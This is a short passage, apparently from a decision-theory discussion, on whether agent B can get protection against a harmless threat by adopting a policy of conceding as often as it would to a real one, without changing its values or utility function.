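B might get the same protection without changing its values by adopting a policy of conceding to the harmless threat exactly as often as it would to the real one. The as-if-unmodified rule would then have no effect, because there would be no modification to disregard. But A would have to read and trust that policy, because B's utility function would still show that B doesn't care whether A runs the calculation.
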